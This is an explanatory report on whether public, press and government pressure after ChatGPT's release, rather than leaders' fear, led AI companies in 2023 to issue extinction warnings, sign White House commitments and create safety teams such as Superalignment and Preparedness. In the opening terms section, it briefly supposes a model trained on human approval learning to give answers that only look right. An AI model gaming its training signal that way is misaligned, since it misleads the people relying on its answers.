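# Outside pressure after ChatGPT as a cause of AI companies' risk statements and safety teams in 2023

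## What happened in 2023 and the question it raises

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers typed questions in fluent prose. Over the following year the heads of several leading AI companies signed a statement that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a threat to humanity, seven companies made safety pledges to the White House, and OpenAI announced two new teams to address the most severe risks from its own models. Newspapers, the public and governments also gave AI far more attention that year than before. The usual explanation is that executives feared a catastrophe and hired people to prevent one. But public attention and the threat of regulation could also have led the companies both to issue the warnings and to create the teams, so the executives' fear may not be why the teams were created.

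### Companies and terms

Five companies appear throughout this report. OpenAI, whose chief executive is Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Dario Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several former colleagues in 2021, and the company makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind, run by Demis Hassabis, is Google's AI division. Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and built OpenAI's models into its own products. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, trains the Llama models and lets outsiders download them.

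A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly fit the term in 2023. Microsoft fits it less well, because it relied on OpenAI's models for its main AI products. Training and running such models takes compute, meaning computing power, mostly on specialised chips. Compute is scarce and expensive even for rich companies, and research teams that want to run experiments on large models compete for it with product teams, so a promise of compute can matter as much to researchers as a promise of salaries.

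Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers intend. This can be difficult because, for example, a model trained by rewarding the answers people like may learn to produce answers that only look right. A safety team is a named group of employees whose main work is reducing harm from the company's models. One group may stop users from running scams with a chatbot, another may test whether a model could help somebody build a biological weapon, and another may work on the alignment of systems that do not yet exist. A company can therefore have a large safety team with nobody working to prevent human extinction.

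A risk statement is a public statement by a company or its leaders that AI could cause catastrophe. Outside pressure means public attention, press coverage, and actual or threatened government action, taken together.

### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

| Date | Days after ChatGPT | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | 0 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | 104 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model |
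| 22 March 2023 | 112 | The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes an open letter calling for a pause in training models stronger than GPT-4 |
| 4 May 2023 | 155 | The heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI meet the President and Vice President at the White House |
| 16 May 2023 | 167 | Altman testifies before a Senate subcommittee |
| 30 May 2023 | 181 | The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, publishes the extinction statement |
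| 5 July 2023 | 217 | OpenAI announces Superalignment |
| 21 July 2023 | 233 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House |
| 12 September 2023 | 286 | Eight more companies join them |
| 26 October 2023 | 330 | OpenAI announces Preparedness |
| 30 October 2023 | 334 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| 1 November 2023 | 336 | The UK's AI Safety Summit opens at Bletchley Park |

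The pause letter asked developers to stop for at least six months, and most heads of the largest companies did not sign it. Altman complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). On the day Altman testified in May, two Senate panels held hearings on AI, one on rules for the technology and one on the government's own use of it, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's client note *“Oversight of AI” and “Artificial Intelligence in Government” Hearings* (2023).

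The extinction statement followed two weeks later. Its single sentence, published in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), states that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It does not propose a pause, a law or spending. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed, including Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, also signed. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) noted that Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, did not sign, and CIO Dive found no signatory from Amazon. The statement does not give the leaders' reasons for signing.

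On 5 July, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). The company wrote that systems much smarter than people "could lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction", and that it wanted to solve the problem of controlling them within four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who already led alignment research at OpenAI, would lead the team. OpenAI also promised the effort 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

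Governments became prominent again in the autumn. On 13 September, the day after the second group of companies made its pledges, senators held a closed-door forum with AI executives. On 26 October, OpenAI announced Preparedness, its team for measuring and guarding against catastrophic misuse and autonomy risks. The executive order, issued four days later, directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to write guidelines for developing AI safely, and it set new benchmarks for safety and security. At Bletchley, 28 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed a joint declaration on AI safety, and the UK announced a government institute to study the risks of advanced models. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), an annual compilation from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), includes the dates of the July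 commitments, the executive order and the summit in its timeline.

### How far pressure rose

The useful measures of outside pressure are those taken the same way before and after ChatGPT's release, because a busy year can give the impression that pressure rose even if it didn't.

News coverage gives the clearest measure of the rise in attention to AI. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, covering the six months on either side of ChatGPT's launch. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it, a factor of about 6.4, although the paper's abstract puts it at ten. Google searches for AI rose in the same pattern. The researchers left out newspapers behind paywalls. They also warn that Google, which they used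 to find the articles, may favour recent ones, so the true factor could be somewhat smaller. The collection ends on 31 May 2023, one day after the extinction statement, so that statement can have caused almost none of the rise.

The coverage also presented AI as a danger more often. Ryazanov and colleagues had two people read 400 sentences that used the language of danger, half from before the launch and half from after. One reader judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones; the other reader's figures were 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from sentences about specific abuses such as email fraud and cheating in exams, but vague alarm about "AI risks" also roughly doubled. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the Swedish press, found a similar pattern. From January 2023, articles about short-term risks multiplied, while those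 about long-term risks rose more modestly. Journalists were therefore pressing the companies mostly about fraud, cheating and a general unease. Extinction was a minor theme, so a company that was only repeating its critics' concerns would not obviously have chosen it.

Public opinion shifted later than the news, or at least the shift appeared later in polls. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center (2026) has asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life leaves them more excited or more concerned. In November 2021, when the question was worded slightly differently, 37% were more concerned than excited. In mid-December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, the figure was 38%. By the first week of August 2023 it was 52%, and it has been between 50% and 52% in every wave since. The December poll is not strictly a pre-launch baseline, but its closeness to the 2021 figure suggests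 that the launch had not yet changed many minds.

The 14-point rise in concern is too large to be explained by more people having heard of AI. In Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*, the share who had heard "a lot" about AI grew by only 7 points, to 33%, and concern rose among people with similar levels of awareness. Among those who had heard a lot, the share who were mostly concerned rose from 31% in December 2022 to 47% in August 2023, and among those who had heard a little it rose by 19 points. The polling company Ipsos, which surveys many countries, also found a rise. In its survey, which Stanford HAI's *The 2024 AI Index Report* (2024) summarises, 52% of respondents were nervous about AI products in 2023, 13 points more than in 2022.

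Unlike the news counts, the August poll cannot show whether public worry came before the companies' warnings. Pew ran it two months after the extinction statement, and people who had read that AI's makers feared the technology might well have become more worried as a result. The companies may therefore have caused some of the pressure they faced in the second half of 2023.

Government activity on AI rose by most measures in 2023. Stanford HAI found 88 bills concerning AI in the United States Congress in 2022 and 181 in 2023, though the calendar probably accounts for part of that increase, because 2023 was the first year of a two-year Congress and members introduce many of their bills in the first year. Bills in state legislatures rose from 61 to 150. Mentions of "artificial intelligence" in the proceedings of 80 national legislatures rose from 1,247 to 2,175, and American federal agencies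 issued 25 regulations touching on AI, up 56%. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* chapter, published a year later, gives 1,557 mentions for 2023 across 75 countries, so the legislative counts are comparable only within one edition.

Very little of this became law. Congress passed one of the 181 AI bills before it, and across 128 countries the number of AI-related laws passed fell from 39 in 2022 to 28 in 2023. But the threat of regulation grew. Companies that summer faced hearings, draft rules and an executive order in preparation, but few new legal duties.

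Other evidence suggests that the threat grew in late spring 2023, which the yearly totals are too coarse to show. Bloomberg Law's *AI Influencers Pound Capitol Hill Hallways to Shape Legislation* (2023) described a "flurry" of hearings and briefings since May. *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023), from the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, covered 28 congressional hearings on AI that year. Without a comparable count for 2022, that number doesn't prove a rise, but the group found that lawmakers moved during the year from discussing a new federal agency for AI to discussing particular harms and each sector's existing regulators. Lawmakers were therefore more actively considering a regulator with power over frontier developers as such when Altman testified than at the end of the year. AI also drew attention away from older debates. Tech Policy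 Press' *Welcome to Session 2 of the 118th US Congress* reported that bills on privacy, competition and social media "struggled for attention".

### The voluntary commitments

The most concrete result of government pressure that summer was a list of eight promises from seven companies. President Biden received the companies at the White House on 21 July. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien class four of them as tech giants (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) and three as AI labs (OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, a start-up with its own chatbot).

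*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) gives the full text of the companies' promises. On safety, they promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, which the industry calls red-teaming, and to share what they learn about risks with one another and with governments. The red-teaming was to cover biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical machinery, bias, and models' ability to copy themselves. On security, they promised to protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could run) and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The remaining four promises were to help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, to publish reports on what models can and cannot do, to prioritise research on the risks AI poses to society, and to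 build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The seventh promise, on research, comes closest to the subject of safety teams. It concerns "societal risks" and lists bias, discrimination and loss of privacy. An explanatory sentence adds that companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" and to advancing AI safety research. The first promise also covers research on interpretability, which is the study of how a model arrives at its decisions, and on making models harder to misuse. None of the eight promises requires a company to create a team, hire a given number of people or spend a given sum, so OpenAI could have signed without Superalignment. The hazards listed for red-teaming, however, are close to the work that OpenAI gave Preparedness three months later.

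None of the promises was binding, as the law firm Jones Day pointed out in *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). The companies intended them to hold until regulation on the same issues came into force, and the White House described them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Promises that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than anything then on the market, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2. Some companies later kept their promises better than others.

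Eight more companies joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The White House called the pledges a "bridge to government action" in its announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), changed the scope by using each company's own most advanced model as the benchmark. This was probably because a firm like Adobe or Salesforce might never build a model stronger than GPT-4, so under the July wording it would have promised almost nothing about its models.

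### Announcements and decisions

OpenAI announced Superalignment 36 days after the extinction statement. The companies made their commitments to the government 16 days later, and OpenAI announced Preparedness 97 days after that. Taken alone, this order favours the usual reading, at least for the first team, because leaders warned of extinction and OpenAI set up a team to address the risk before the companies signed anything for the government.

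But companies choose when to announce things, so the order of announcements may not match the order of decisions. A plan that commits a fifth of a company's compute for four years takes time to settle, and OpenAI had probably begun on it before 30 May. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported that, according to what Leike wrote at the time, most of OpenAI's existing alignment team had joined the new one. So part of what OpenAI announced in July was older work with a new name, new leadership and a larger promise.

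The dates of the government's actions are just as misleading. By 21 July the White House had already consulted twenty other governments about the commitments, according to its fact sheet of that day, preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Officials cannot have done that in a few days, so the companies were very likely discussing the pledges when OpenAI published its post on 5 July. The President and Vice President had met the heads of four of the companies, including OpenAI, two months before that. The fact sheet also mentioned a coming executive order and the British summit, so OpenAI had known about both for at least three months when it announced Preparedness in the last week of October.

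Pressure could therefore have influenced the companies before any of their announcements. It might have led OpenAI to create a team that would not otherwise have existed, or only to publicise, on a convenient date, a team that its researchers wanted anyway. The public record of 2023 looks the same in both cases.

The statements and the teams, taken together, are similarly ambiguous. Two things can occur together because one causes the other or because a common cause produces both, as cold weather raises both coat sales and heating bills. Statements about catastrophe and teams to prevent it both appeared within a year of ChatGPT, while press coverage multiplied and legislators drafted bills. Did the leaders' belief in the danger lead to the staffing, or did outside pressure lead to both the statements and the teams?

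## How outside pressure could produce both the statements and the teams

At least four causal models fit the events of 2023. They differ in what started the events, and so in what would have happened without that cause. In the table below, an arrow means "causes".

| Model | Causal links |
|---|---|
| Belief | leaders' fear of catastrophe → risk statements; the same fear → safety teams |
| Pressure | outside pressure → risk statements; outside pressure → safety teams |
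| Capability | more capable models → alarm among insiders → statements and teams; more capable models → public alarm → outside pressure |
| Release | outside pressure → staff, money and compute for safety; beliefs of leaders and researchers → what the teams work on |

In the belief model, which is the usual reading, a leader who fears catastrophe both warns of it and hires people to prevent it. Fear is the common cause, and the warning, such as the one-sentence statement of 30 May, doesn't cause the hiring. In the pressure model, the common cause is outside pressure. Hearings, headlines and draft laws lead a company to say that it takes the danger seriously and to set up a team as evidence.

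The pressure model does not require anybody to lie. A chief executive could sincerely fear extinction, sign a statement about it, and still approve a safety team only because senators were asking questions. Under the model, the company would not have created the team without outside pressure, even with the same fears.

In the capability model, advances in the technology come first. A company tests a model before selling it, so its staff see the new abilities before the public does, as some insiders did with GPT-4. If those abilities alarm both staff and the public, insiders' warnings and public pressure rise together without either causing the other. Crediting public pressure with the safety teams would then be the same mistake that, under the pressure model, people make when they credit belief.

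In the release model, pressure and belief have different effects. Suppose researchers have asked for years for more compute to study alignment, and their managers agree in the year the White House calls. Pressure explains why the managers agreed that year, and the researchers' beliefs explain why the compute went to alignment rather than to catching fraudsters. The team would not exist in that form without both.

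### How a common cause creates a misleading correlation

An invented example shows how strong a correlation a common cause can create. Suppose an analyst collects many observations of companies, half from a quiet period, when pressure P is 0, and half from a period of high pressure, when P is 1. The analyst scores each company's warnings as S = 2P + e and the size of its safety teams as T = 3P + u, where e and u are independent random noise, each with a variance of 1. In these equations S has no effect on T, and belief is not a variable.

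Because P is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, its variance is 0.25. The variance of S is therefore 4 × 0.25 + 1 = 2, and the variance of T is 9 × 0.25 + 1 = 3.25. Their covariance, which measures how far they move together, is 2 × 3 × 0.25 = 1.5. The correlation across all the data is 1.5 / √(2 × 3.25), or about 0.59. On the best-fitting line, each extra unit of warning goes with 0.75 extra units of team, so an analyst might conclude that companies whose leaders worry more hire more. But P is constant within both the quiet period and the period of high pressure, so only the two independent noises vary and the correlation within each period is zero.

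Comparing companies only within a period removes the false link if the analyst sorts the observations correctly. If 20% of the observations in each group belong to the other, pressure still varies within each group, with a variance of 0.16, and the correlation within each group is about 0.48, so most of the false link remains. Counts of news articles and bills only roughly measure the pressure on a given company in a given month, so a link between statements and teams that remains after controlling for these counts is weak evidence that belief caused the teams.

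In this example, P is the same for every company at any one time, so it can explain why companies did more in 2023 than in 2021, but not why one company did more than another in the same month. Explaining that difference requires pressure to affect some companies more strongly than others. A company's exposure is how strongly pressure affects it. If half the companies have an exposure of 0.5 and half have 1.5, and P is multiplied by exposure in both equations, nothing changes in the quiet period. Under high pressure, the more exposed companies now warn more and hire more, and the correlation between companies is again 0.59, although belief still has no effect.

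OpenAI and Meta faced the same Congress and the same newspapers but behaved differently. To explain the difference by outside pressure, an analyst would need evidence of how exposed each company was to pressure that doesn't come from the company's behaviour. Otherwise the argument is circular, because the analyst would use the size of a company's safety team to infer its exposure and then use the exposure to explain the team.

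### Why a company under pressure would hire safety staff

Correlations don't explain why a company would respond to pressure from senators by hiring researchers. Economists and sociologists proposed several reasons decades before ChatGPT, mostly in studies of pollution and bureaucracy.

A company under outside pressure may restrain itself to head off a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) explain in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that people who want a stricter rule must spend time and money to get it, so a company can deter them by restraining itself first. Suppose, with invented figures, that a law would be worth 10 to the public and a campaign for it would cost 6. People would campaign, for a net gain of 4. If the company voluntarily delivers 5 of those 10, the law would add only another 5, which is less than the campaign costs, so nobody campaigns and the company avoids the law.

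Maxwell and colleagues also looked for this behaviour in data on toxic chemical releases. They used growth in the membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that a greater threat led firms to cut their releases. The measure is imperfect, because growing environmental concern could have increased membership and also changed the minds of customers and managers. Still, the firms did pollute less, so a company that acts to avoid a law may be making a real effort.

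This logic applies only partly to AI. Voluntary restraint deters campaigners if they can see it. An American government register recorded chemical emissions from each plant, but no such register recorded how much compute a frontier developer gave to alignment. A scrubber also tends to stay on a chimney once installed, whereas a company can quickly dissolve a team. Nor did the White House treat the voluntary commitments as a substitute for law, though the companies may still have hoped that good behaviour would lead to a milder or later law.

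Innes and Sam (2008) list further motives that economists have suggested for voluntary cuts in pollution. A firm may want to avoid lawsuits, boycotts or frequent inspections. It may also want stricter standards because they can raise its rivals' costs. A rule requiring a large safety team would add little cost for a company that already has one, while a smaller competitor would have to start hiring. An executive who asks Congress for regulation may therefore be sincere, may expect it to cost competitors more, or both.

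Companies also copy one another. DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, explained why organisations in the same field become so similar by naming three kinds of pressure. Coercive pressure comes from those with power over an organisation, such as governments and funders. Mimetic pressure is the pull to imitate others, and normative pressure comes from a profession's shared training and standards. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, retells one of the cases behind the argument, that of WNET, New York's public television station. In the 1980s it lost much of its government funding and feared upsetting its critics in Washington. It hired consultants, who recommended a more top-down structure that would look modern, and the station ended up resembling any other broadcaster.

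Frontier developers in 2023 met the conditions for copying. DiMaggio and Powell link growing similarity among organisations to unclear goals and uncertain technology, and nobody had settled what a responsible AI company should look like. Harrison adds that organisations grow alike as employees move between them, and Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI. A company can also face normative pressure from its own researchers, whom it may need to satisfy to keep them. But copying cannot explain why the first company set up a given kind of team. Boxenbaum also notes in *Isomorphism, diffusion and decoupling* that recent scholars treat similarity as a possible outcome of the spread of ideas, so two companies could take up the same idea and build quite different teams.

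A company can also adopt a policy or create a team in public while leaving its daily practice unchanged, which is known as decoupling. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, distinguish an organisation's formal structure (its departments, posts and official policies) from its daily work. They argue that organisations often adopt a structure because public opinion, the law or a profession regards it as proper, and that the structure brings legitimacy and resources whether or not it works. Meyer and Rowan's examples include safety and pollution programmes. Managers avoid inspecting the structure closely, because they might find that it does little, and they keep its goals vague. Hospitals, for example, treat patients but try to ignore figures on cure rates.

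Alignment research would be easy to decouple. Meyer and Rowan count research and development units among the organisations whose output is hard to judge, and outsiders can hardly judge research on controlling machines that do not yet exist. Companies in one industry should then have similar departments on paper but quite different practices. But Meyer and Rowan also write that the confidence and good faith such structures generate is "in no way fraudulent", because people who commit themselves to a structure in public also work in private to make it succeed. A team that managers set up for show can do serious work if its members believe in it, which is close to the release model.

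Two studies of corporate ethics programmes give the release model some support. *Corporate ethics programs as control systems* found that outside factors influenced a programme's scope more than managers' ethical commitment did. Commitment had more influence on the programme's orientation, meaning how much it relied on enforcing rules and how much on shared values. *Integrated and decoupled corporate social performance* (1999), which draws on surveys and archives, found that outside pressure was associated with programmes that a company could easily separate from its ordinary work. Commitment from top managers was associated with both these and well-integrated programmes, so a safety team's detachment from the rest of a company doesn't show that the company's leaders were insincere. An ethics programme is also much cheaper than a fifth of a company's compute, so these results may not hold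 where the sums are large.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Researchers have unusually good measurements of one earlier case of safety promises made under pressure, in the American chemical industry. The share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and polls showed that most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the industry's main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Nash observes that American trade associations' environmental codes have appeared only in industries that citizens and government see as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

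Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required firms to perform certain functions and employ certain specialists, but did not state how far pollution had to fall. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had expelled nobody for failing to meet the requirements.

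In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether members reduced their toxic emissions faster than other firms. They used the government's register of toxic releases for 1987 to 1996, which covers years before and after the programme began. Their sample included 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions differed from the prediction. Finally, they compared how fast members and other firms improved their scores and total emissions from year to year.

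Members improved their scores more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox then ran a stricter test that compared each firm only with itself over time, to remove any lasting differences between firms. The effect of membership was no longer statistically significant, but few firms joined or left after 1990, so the test had few changes in membership to draw on. King and Lenox caution against claiming that the programme did harm, but they found no sign that it helped. Their models also explain only a small part of the variation in improvement, so other factors may matter. For instance, members may have reported their emissions more honestly or had less room to improve.

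Yet the industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade. Non-members improved faster after 1990, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have improved non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing critics' attention to the firms outside it. Lenox later credited the long-run improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). On that account, pressure changed what firms did and led them to create a programme that itself did little. Similarly, an AI company could set up a safety team in the same year its products became safer without the team having caused the improvement.

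Chemical firms that were more exposed to outside pressure were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, the industry's safety programme. In 1990, members were more likely to be large, to concentrate on chemicals and to have well-known names. King and Lenox measured fame by asking business students which names or brands they recognised. Firms that polluted more than their peers were also more likely to belong, probably because they had more to gain from looking respectable. If AI is similar, the developers with the largest safety teams may be those with the riskiest products or the best-known names. A large team would then be poor evidence that a company is safer than its rivals.

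The chemical firms shared a reputation. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when it fails to regulate itself, so each firm is tempted to leave the effort to others. This also means that a trade body can help its members by improving the industry's image without reducing its pollution. The comparison with AI works well for fraud and bias, which harm a company mainly by damaging its reputation, but less well for extinction, which would kill the executives too. A leader who expected that would have a reason to act even without outside pressure.

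Inspection may explain why some self-regulation schemes work and others don't. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's scheme, which Joseph Rees judged highly successful. The nuclear scheme involved fewer companies, and a government regulator could inspect their plants and shut them down. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance. By 2002, the Duke Chronicle reported, the chemical industry had replaced its codes with a new management system and a mandatory security programme verified by outsiders. Pressure from inspectors therefore probably produces more real work than pressure from reporters, and frontier developers in 2023 faced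 mostly reporters and legislators.

### Pressure that the companies helped to create

The companies also created some of the outside pressure. OpenAI chose to release ChatGPT, and most of the attention followed. When the heads of the largest developers warned of extinction, they gave journalists a story and legislators a reason to hold hearings. The older theory allows for this. Meyer and Rowan write that an organisation's survival depends partly on its leaders' capacity to shape the environment they must satisfy. A company that hopes to raise its rivals' costs also has a motive to encourage regulation.

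Feedback of this kind makes belief harder to rule out as a cause. Suppose a leader's fear leads to a warning, the warning adds to public pressure, and the pressure leads the company to fund a team. Belief has then caused the team indirectly, but an analyst who compared companies or months with equal pressure would find no link between warnings and teams, just as the pressure model implies. The numerical example has the same limitation, because the correlation within each period would also be zero if S caused P and P caused T. To distinguish the two explanations, an analyst would need to know the order of events or find a change in pressure that the companies didn't cause.

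Leaders' belief in the risks can also matter even if pressure would have been enough without it. Suppose a company funds a safety team whenever its leaders are afraid or the government is threatening to act. Both conditions held at OpenAI in 2023, so either one alone would have been enough to keep the team. Fear was therefore unnecessary that year. But it would be wrong to conclude that fear had no effect, because it would have kept the team going in a year without government threats.

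Comparing one year with another can hide the influence of a steady belief. If a leader was as frightened in 2021 as in 2023, fear can't explain why the company hired more people in 2023, though outside pressure could. Fear may still explain why the company had any alignment researchers in 2021, and why it had someone who could lead a larger team when the money came.

### What each model predicts

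The models lead to different expectations about the historical record.

| | Belief | Pressure | Capability | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Warnings and teams exist before ChatGPT and grow with leaders' fears | Both are rare before ChatGPT and cluster around hearings and draft laws | Both follow internal tests of new models, ahead of public alarm | Researchers and plans exist before ChatGPT; large budgets come after |
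| Stated reasons | Private papers cite catastrophe, as public ones do | Private papers cite regulators, the press and reputation | Private papers cite what particular models can do | Researchers cite catastrophe; the managers who find the money cite outside events |
| Resources | Teams get what the company promised, even at a cost to products | Teams get enough to be visible, and more only where outsiders can check | Allocation grows as models become more capable | The total follows pressure; its division among subjects follows belief |
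| Differences between companies | Follow leaders' views | Follow exposure | Follow who has the most capable models | Size follows exposure; subject follows leaders' and researchers' views |
| When pressure falls | Teams keep their staff and compute | Teams shrink, merge or disappear | Teams grow as long as models improve | Budgets shrink; committed staff protest, leave or carry on with less |

Early safety teams count against a strict version of the pressure model, but they fit the other three models, so they don't establish that fear drove the hiring of 2023. A team's growth also means little unless it is compared with the company's growth. If a developer doubles both its whole staff and its alignment team, the team's share of the staff stays the same.

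The reasons companies give publicly are the weakest evidence of their motives, because a company would cite the dangers of AI in its announcement whichever explanation is true. A reason counts for more when the speaker had cause to say something else or did not expect it to become public, as in sworn testimony or an internal email. Former employees often speak more freely than current ones, though some have quarrels with the company that affect what they say.

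A safety team that receives less than its company promised fits the pressure model, but it also fits a sincere leader who lost an argument with the product managers, or a frightened one who still had customers to serve. The shortfall shows how much the leaders would give up for safety, which is better evidence of how strongly they believe in the risks than any statement. Effort that outsiders could not see is more informative, because a company that acts only for an audience has no reason to fund it. Generous support for unpublicised research would therefore be good evidence for belief or alarm.

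With only five or so companies to compare, almost any explanation can be made to fit. The explanations also overlap. OpenAI had the most famous product and some of the most capable models, and its chief executive had signed the extinction statement, so belief, outside pressure and capability would each lead us to expect it to do a lot on both risk statements and safety teams. Companies for which the explanations predict different things, such as one under heavy outside pressure whose leaders dismiss the risk, are more useful for telling them apart.

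A fall in pressure offers the strongest test because it removes one cause and leaves the others in place. The test works only if pressure falls for reasons unrelated to the danger, such as an election or a war that fills the news. If pressure fell because new evidence made AI look safer, leaders who feared AI would also worry less, so the belief model would predict smaller teams too. Teams can also outlast their causes, since managers are slow to close departments. Different sources of pressure can also change separately. In Pew's surveys, Americans were as concerned about AI in later years as in August 2023, so any fall in pressure after 2023 must have come from governments or the press. A later rise in pressure would provide a second test. The pressure model predicts new teams and promises when the threat of government action returns, even if leaders' views have not changed.

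## What leaders said and which safety teams existed before ChatGPT

AI leaders voiced fears of catastrophe and AI companies had safety teams before ChatGPT, so outside pressure in 2023 did not create either. In 2011, a co-founder of DeepMind ranked AI as the century's greatest risk. Altman wrote much the same in 2015, and by 2022 OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all employed alignment researchers. But even without political pressure, leaders may have wanted to win over investors, donors or recruits, so the audience for each early warning matters as well as its date.

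### Early warnings and their audiences

Shane Legg founded DeepMind in 2010 with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. A year later, according to NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, he gave an interview to Less Wrong, a web forum where many readers already worried about AI. Asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, he guessed "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" within a year of human-level AI, and added that nobody had a good estimate. He called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second.

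Legg had a little to gain from that audience, since a new company needs recruits and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit popular with the forum's readers, had once given him a $10,000 prize. The warning was less likely to impress Peter Thiel, who put up £1.4 million of DeepMind's first £2 million, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*. Thiel had said in 2009 that he was less afraid of a robot uprising than of waiting too long for the new technology.

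Hodson also reports that, according to a person familiar with the deal, Google and DeepMind signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before Google bought the company in 2014. It gave an ethics board control over any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind might build, meaning a system that could match people at most intellectual tasks. Another source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board. The agreement stayed out of the press for about five years, so the founders can't have wanted it for publicity. But it also protected them from a much richer owner, so they might have asked for it even if they cared only about keeping control.

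Hassabis was milder in public. In a 2015 BBC interview, *Google's Demis Hassabis*, Ahmed asked him about warnings from Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Hassabis said their concerns were "valid" and that people should debate them decades before the technology became powerful. He dismissed the *Terminator* films as unrealistic and thought it "much too early to think about regulation". By then he worked for Google, which had little reason to want alarm about its own research. Hodson later found that DeepMind managed its publicity carefully, partly to avoid scaring the public about AGI. Press attention led Hassabis to reassure people in 2015, but in 2023 he signed the extinction statement, so attention alone can't explain why a leader issues a warning.

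Altman gave his warning in early 2015, before he ran an AI company. At the time he headed Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, and his blog's likely readers were founders and investors. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. He explained that a machine might wipe people out without hating them, while pursuing some other goal, much as people wash their hands without wishing bacteria ill.

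In a second post the next day, Altman asked governments to regulate AI, eight years before he testified to the Senate. He proposed that companies periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Beyond a certain point, developers might have to work on computers cut off from networks and get human approval for each round of a program's self-improvement. He also wanted generous public funding for groups that complied, especially those doing safety research, and said the United States would need a new agency. He thanked Dario Amodei in particular for reading drafts, so the future heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing the danger.

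Altman had no financial or reputational stake in AGI when he published the posts, which is partly why a commenter on *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence*, a page that reprints both, considers them honest. That had changed by 25 May 2015, about three months later, when he emailed Musk to suggest a "Manhattan Project for AI" so that somebody other than Google would build the technology first. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Altman promised that the project would comply with all regulation and "aggressively support" it. On 24 June he told Musk that "safety should be a first-class requirement".

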